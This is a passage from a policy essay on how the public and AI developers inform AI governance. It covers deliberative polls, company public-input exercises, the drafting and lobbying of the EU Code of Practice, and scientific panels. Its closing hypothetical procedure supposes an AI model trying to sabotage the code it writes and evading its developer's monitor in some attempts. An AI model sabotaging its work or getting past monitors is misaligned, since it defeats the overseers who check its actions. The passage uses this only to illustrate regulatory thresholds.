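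A deliberative poll is similar but measures opinions rather than asking for an agreed text. In November 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how participants questioned experts, talked in small groups and read briefing materials that outside groups had checked for balance. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it.

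Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners in the project. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Those are reasonable questions for a company designing a product, but they assume that companies will release agents. As at Asilomar, the organisers limited what the participants could decide. Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's names a product that changed as a result.

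The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had run a poll on legislation a month earlier. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The researchers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people to help show whether the discussion changed people's minds or opinion was shifting anyway.

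OpenAI reports a clearer effect from public input. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. The company compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI said it would adopt some of the proposed changes to its rules, and it deferred or rejected others.

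The 80% figure is a weaker endorsement than it looks. Participants didn't read the rules themselves, and they judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and didn't show them the final changes. It acknowledges most of these limits. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules, so the public had the least influence over those rules, where its input might have been most important.

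In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained a test model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public's version performed as well as the company's own or better. Anthropic later added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. The public did influence those rules, but the company decided which principle to take.

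*Living constitutions* (2026) distinguishes between asking people for their views and giving them authority. Public feedback can show that a model doesn't follow its stated rules, but the paper argues that only a body with delegated authority can settle a conflict between values. None of the company exercises gave participants that authority.

Governments don't necessarily do better at acting on the public's views. Around 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries spent three months discussing democracy and technology, including AI, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that these will "inform" the Commission's work, which doesn't commit it to adopting any of them. In Canada, officials used AI models to summarise more than 11,000 submissions on the country's AI strategy. They didn't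 say how many people held each view, and the summary repeated much of what the AI minister had already argued for, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined public comments on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and concluded that policymakers in all three countries were not responding to public concerns.

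### Does the public know enough?

Most people can't judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good, and nobody should ask them to estimate the one-in-10,000 chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50% on average, roughly three times the mean estimate among AI researchers. The attendees chose to come, so they don't represent the public, but the gap suggests that a show of hands is a poor way to measure risk.

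Laypeople can learn enough to judge a technical trade-off. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and a structural engineer. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council agreed. The board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, but this time people who lived near the laboratories took part in the decision.

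Technologists have gaps in their knowledge too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many machine learning experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried. Its author regards scepticism about AI risk as dangerous, so a sceptic might have chosen different ideas to ask about. Still, skill in building models doesn't guarantee knowledge of how they might cause harm.

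Another objection is that deliberation takes too long. The European panel needed three months, and companies are already releasing agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* accepts this point and argues for gathering public views quickly. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes one method, which combines public discussion with expert advice and uses GPT-4 to speed up the work.

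Some decisions are more urgent than others. If an AI agent is inside a hospital's computers, there is no time to convene 150 citizens. But a limit on acceptable risk could stay in force for years, and three months is about as long as the wait Dario Amodei wants between models. Officials can apply the limit in an afternoon if a legislature has set it in advance.

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Officials can't show a public panel an unrepaired flaw in the banking system or the details of a germ that a model helped design. The panel could still recommend a limit, such as that no company may release a model with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 10,000 people. Testers with security clearance would judge whether each model met it. The public would have to trust those testers, though a few elected representatives with clearance could check their work. Developers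 will also want to keep commercial facts secret, such as launch dates, but those give officials a much weaker reason to shut the public out.

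## What rules let developers inform a decision without making it?

A government that wants developers' knowledge has to settle in advance who chooses the questions, who writes the text, what interests people must declare, and who makes the decision. Existing arrangements settle these differently.

| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | Who writes | What people declare | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
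| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | EU lawmakers, through the AI Act | 13 independent experts | The Commission chose experts without financial interests | The Commission and member states accept or reject the text, and each company chooses whether to sign |
| International AI Safety Report | The governments that commissioned it | Yoshua Bengio and a team of researchers | The report lists its authors' employers | The writers decide the findings, and governments decide policy |
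| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | 40 experts | Financial, professional and personal conflicts | The panel decides the findings, and governments decide policy |
| Tobacco policy under the World Health Organization treaty | Governments | Officials | Officials' ties to the industry, and their meetings with it | Governments |

### How experts drafted the EU Code

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models broad duties. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, dangers that could spread widely. The voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how a company can meet these duties. Companies that don't sign it must still obey the act.

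The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups and write the Code. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on how companies govern themselves. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists independence, "including absence of financial interests", among the reasons for choosing them.

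Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's web page on the drafting, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published a draft, took comments in meetings and in writing, and revised it. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second draft 336. A third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

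This arrangement kept developers from writing the rules themselves. It also left a series of public drafts, so outsiders can compare the changes with what companies had asked for.

### Who could talk to the drafters?

The Commission gave developers an extra way to reach the experts by inviting them to separate workshops in each round. The first was on 23 October 2024, before the first draft came out.

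*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, found that everyone else had much less access. US companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves but could type questions into an online tool and vote on which ones the experts should answer. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

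*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied favouring anyone and said that everyone could take part on equal terms. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's web page, which describes the developers' workshops as additional to the general meetings.

A better defence is that developers have to follow the rules, so the drafters needed to ask them whether a proposed test was feasible. This justifies extra meetings, but not keeping the minutes from other participants. Insiders told the campaigners that the minutes were withheld despite a promise to share them.

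Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, make the more serious accusation that the Commission held private meetings with a few leading US companies near the end of drafting and showed the latest text only to them. This left other people no time to reply, as they would have had after an early workshop. The companies also had a strong bargaining position, because the Commission wanted them to sign and they could refuse.

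The campaigners also looked at the consultants the Commission hired to help run the process. Wavestone received a partner award from Microsoft at the end of 2024, when it was already helping with the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, and Google and Meta were paying members of the Centre for European Policy Studies. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Someone who summarises hundreds of submissions can affect what the drafters notice, even without drafting any of the Code. The investigation found no slanted summary, and a professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The Commission could have made the summaries easy to check by publishing each one beside the original comments.

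### What changed between the drafts?

The campaigners' best evidence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft sent governments papers that used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk, which companies need only consider. The third draft made it optional. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final Code requires every company that signs the safety chapter to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

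Readers can see both the request and the result here, unlike in a count of meetings. But the drafters may have had their own reason for the change, because the act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate.

Another change affected who decides whether to release a model. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required a company to state when its decisions to develop or release a model would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. The final text, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires it to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input influences those decisions. The word "authorisation" no longer appears, and a company can answer that nobody outside has any influence beyond the results of external tests.

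Lobbying may have contributed to this change, but the law could also explain it. The AI Act doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and a code that explains the act couldn't easily add such a requirement. The experts mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in their closing statement.

The first draft of the rule on outside testing called for "sufficient" independent testing before release but left open who counted as a suitable tester. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the more precise final version, which requires companies to have qualified outsiders assess the model and to give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip the outside assessment if the model is comparably safe to one that has already been assessed, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable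 efforts. Outsiders therefore get good information about a new model, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

### Who signed, and what has happened since?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer is on the list. The AI Act applies to all of these companies if they sell in the EU, but those that haven't signed must prove in some other way that they comply. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

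The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Later that month the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, and the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information is inadequate.

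Those powers are the Code's main advantage over the White House Accord, under which no official can demand an answer. They don't yet show that the Code has made any model safer. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and it does not appear to have fined a developer by early December. For models already on sale when the duties began in August 2025, it has no enforcement powers until August 2027.

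Parts of the Code of Practice still need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than 15 months after the Code, covers how to interpret a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The signatories discuss such questions in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, so they still have a regular channel to the regulator, which other groups lack.

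Mistakes in the Code are also hard to correct. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to excuse companies from some of the records on energy use that the act requires. The Commission replied that it could judge the Code only as a whole. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in February 2026. An all-or-nothing decision prevents officials from quietly rewriting the experts' text for a company, but it also leaves errors in place until the next review, which the AI Office has promised at least every two years.

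### Two scientific bodies that leave policy to governments

Scientists can separate findings from policy more easily when they don't have to write rules. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley and chose its subject. Bengio leads the writing, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. An advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD commented on drafts, as did reviewers from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

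The AI report's writers made no policy recommendations and had the final say on the text, so a company could point out an error but couldn't remove a finding it disliked. The UN's climate panel goes further by publishing its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. If the AI report did the same, readers could see which company objections had changed the text.

The climate panel also lets governments approve its main summary line by line. This makes the findings harder for governments to disown later, but gives each government a chance to soften them. Bengio's report doesn't need that approval, so it can be blunter, but governments can ignore it more easily.

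The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, although the United States voted against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The rules don't exclude company researchers, but members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer.

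The panel's reports have to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. A government could respond to the panel's finding about the exclusion of developing countries by funding local researchers, by requiring tests in more languages, or by doing nothing.

Neither body can make a developer hand over unpublished results. Their reports also take months to write, so they are more useful for a law that will last several years than for a decision about a model due out in March.

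### Should officials avoid the industry altogether?

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, has a stricter rule. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 recommend that officials meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and do so openly. They also recommend that governments reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements with tobacco companies.

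Some critics see this as a model for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) compares technology companies' lobbying with the tobacco industry's. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies to suggest binding rules for contact between governments and AI companies.

If governments applied the tobacco guidelines to AI, they would have to give up the White House Accord and the Paris Call, because neither is enforceable. The workshops for the EU Code could continue if they were necessary and the Commission published the minutes.

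The analogy with tobacco fails in two ways. Smoking has no safe level, so health ministries want less of it, while most governments want hospitals and businesses to use AI. Officials can also test a shop-bought cigarette without asking the manufacturer, but they can't do this with an unreleased model, so a ministry that avoided AI developers would lose the information it needs most.

The tobacco rule also followed decades of well-documented deception about the dangers of smoking. The evidence that AI companies have swayed policy against the public interest is much weaker. Still, officials could adopt the rule's requirements that meetings be necessary and public without treating developers as enemies.

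### What else could governments change?

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding, greater transparency, and better access for civil society. The history of the EU Code shows why each would help.

A regulator that can repeat a company's tests doesn't have to take the company's word for the results. When the Code came out, the experts who wrote its safety chapter urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the act to 200. They pointed to Britain's institute, which paid specialists unusually well, hired them quickly and sent recruiters to California. They also wanted a unit to study where the technology was going, because staff who constantly faced urgent deadlines had no time for this.

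Independent funding would help researchers who now depend on developers for money or computing power. Governments could charge large developers a fee and let a separate research council distribute the money. The companies would still pay for the research, but they couldn't withdraw support from a particular critic.

Officials could publish a record of each meeting with a developer, including any wording the company proposed. Google's and Microsoft's papers on discrimination became public only because campaigners obtained them. US law opens many advisory committee meetings to the public, but usually not private meetings between officials and lobbyists. Consultants and special envoys should also have to declare their interests. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner who says the Commission's AI envoy, Jim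 Hagemann Snabe, owns shares worth millions of euros in AI companies. The European Ombudsman is looking into his appointment.

Many of the civil society groups that worked on the Code relied on one or two people to follow all of it. Paying such groups to take part would be cheap compared with what companies spend. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Giving 20 groups €100,000 each would cost €2 million, less than 6% of that. An independent body should choose the groups, because a ministry might favour its allies.

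Money wouldn't be enough if the groups had no influence, though. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the Code process, while others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

### A procedure for one decision

Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. His proposal would be a good test of these ideas. No government appears to have adopted such a rule, so the procedure below is hypothetical.

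The legislature would act first. It would decide which models the rule covers and what a developer must show before the wait can end. Suppose it requires the developer's monitoring system to catch at least 95% of a model's attempts to sabotage the code it is writing. Engineers can measure that percentage, but whether it is acceptable to miss one attempt in 20 is a political choice, on which a citizens' panel could advise. An agency would then apply the rule to each model:

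1. **The developer supplies the data.** It tells the agency before training begins how much computing power it will use. On the first day of the wait it hands over its test results, incident records and an estimate of how much the model speeds up research. The first draft of the EU Code contained a useful safeguard for this step: the report a company sends to the regulator must be the one its own managers use.
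2. **The agency checks the data.** Its staff repeat the main tests with evaluators whom the agency chooses and pays. Suppose the developer's monitor caught 97 sabotage attempts out of 100. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The agency runs 1,000 attempts, gives the model more time to think, and finds that the monitor catches only 880.
3. **Other people give evidence by day 45.** Rival developers comment on the test method but don't see the company's launch plans. Security researchers suggest kinds of sabotage that the test missed, and hospitals explain what a delay would cost them. The developer's employees can speak to the agency in confidence.
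4. **The head of the agency decides by day 60.** This person owns no shares in AI companies and can't negotiate a different standard with the developer. Since 88% is below 95%, the wait continues for another 30 days while the company improves its monitor. At 97% out of 1,000, the wait would have ended.
5. **The agency publishes its decision.** The public gets the result, the reasons, a list of meetings and any disagreement among the staff. The agency holds back details of unrepaired flaws and sets a date for reconsidering their release.
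6. **A court hears appeals within 30 days.** It asks whether the agency followed the law and had evidence for its decision, without reconsidering whether 95% is the right limit. The wait stays in force in the meantime. People exposed to the risk can appeal too, because otherwise the agency would face lawsuits only when it was strict.

The law also has to cover missed deadlines. If the wait ended automatically, a company could gain by handing over its data late, but if it continued automatically, an understaffed agency could block a model indefinitely. One compromise is to pause the count while the company owes data and end the wait on day 90 unless the agency has given written reasons for extending it.

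The procedure would take at least two months for each model, and four in the example if the company appealed and the court took its full 30 days. Work would continue with older models in the meantime. A developer that finished a new model every three months and waited 90 days each time would always be building with the previous one. The rule is meant to slow this cycle, but it would also delay useful work such as better security tools, so the legislature might allow exceptions for urgent repairs. Developers in countries without the rule wouldn't have to wait.

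Appeals could take much longer without a fixed deadline. The European Commission refused a journalist's request for a risk report by the social media platform X. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2024 and closed it in May 2026, and the Commission still hadn't followed her recommendations, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

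That dispute also shows how easily secrecy can extend to a whole report. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, the Commission refused even to assess the report for release, citing X's commercial interests, an investigation and an audit. The Ombudsman objected that the Commission had applied a general presumption of secrecy instead of assessing the report individually. An AI agency could be required to justify each passage it withholds, and the judges and a few elected representatives could read those passages in private. Everyone else would learn that the monitor had missed 120 attempts in 1,000, but would have to trust the agency about how the model got past it.
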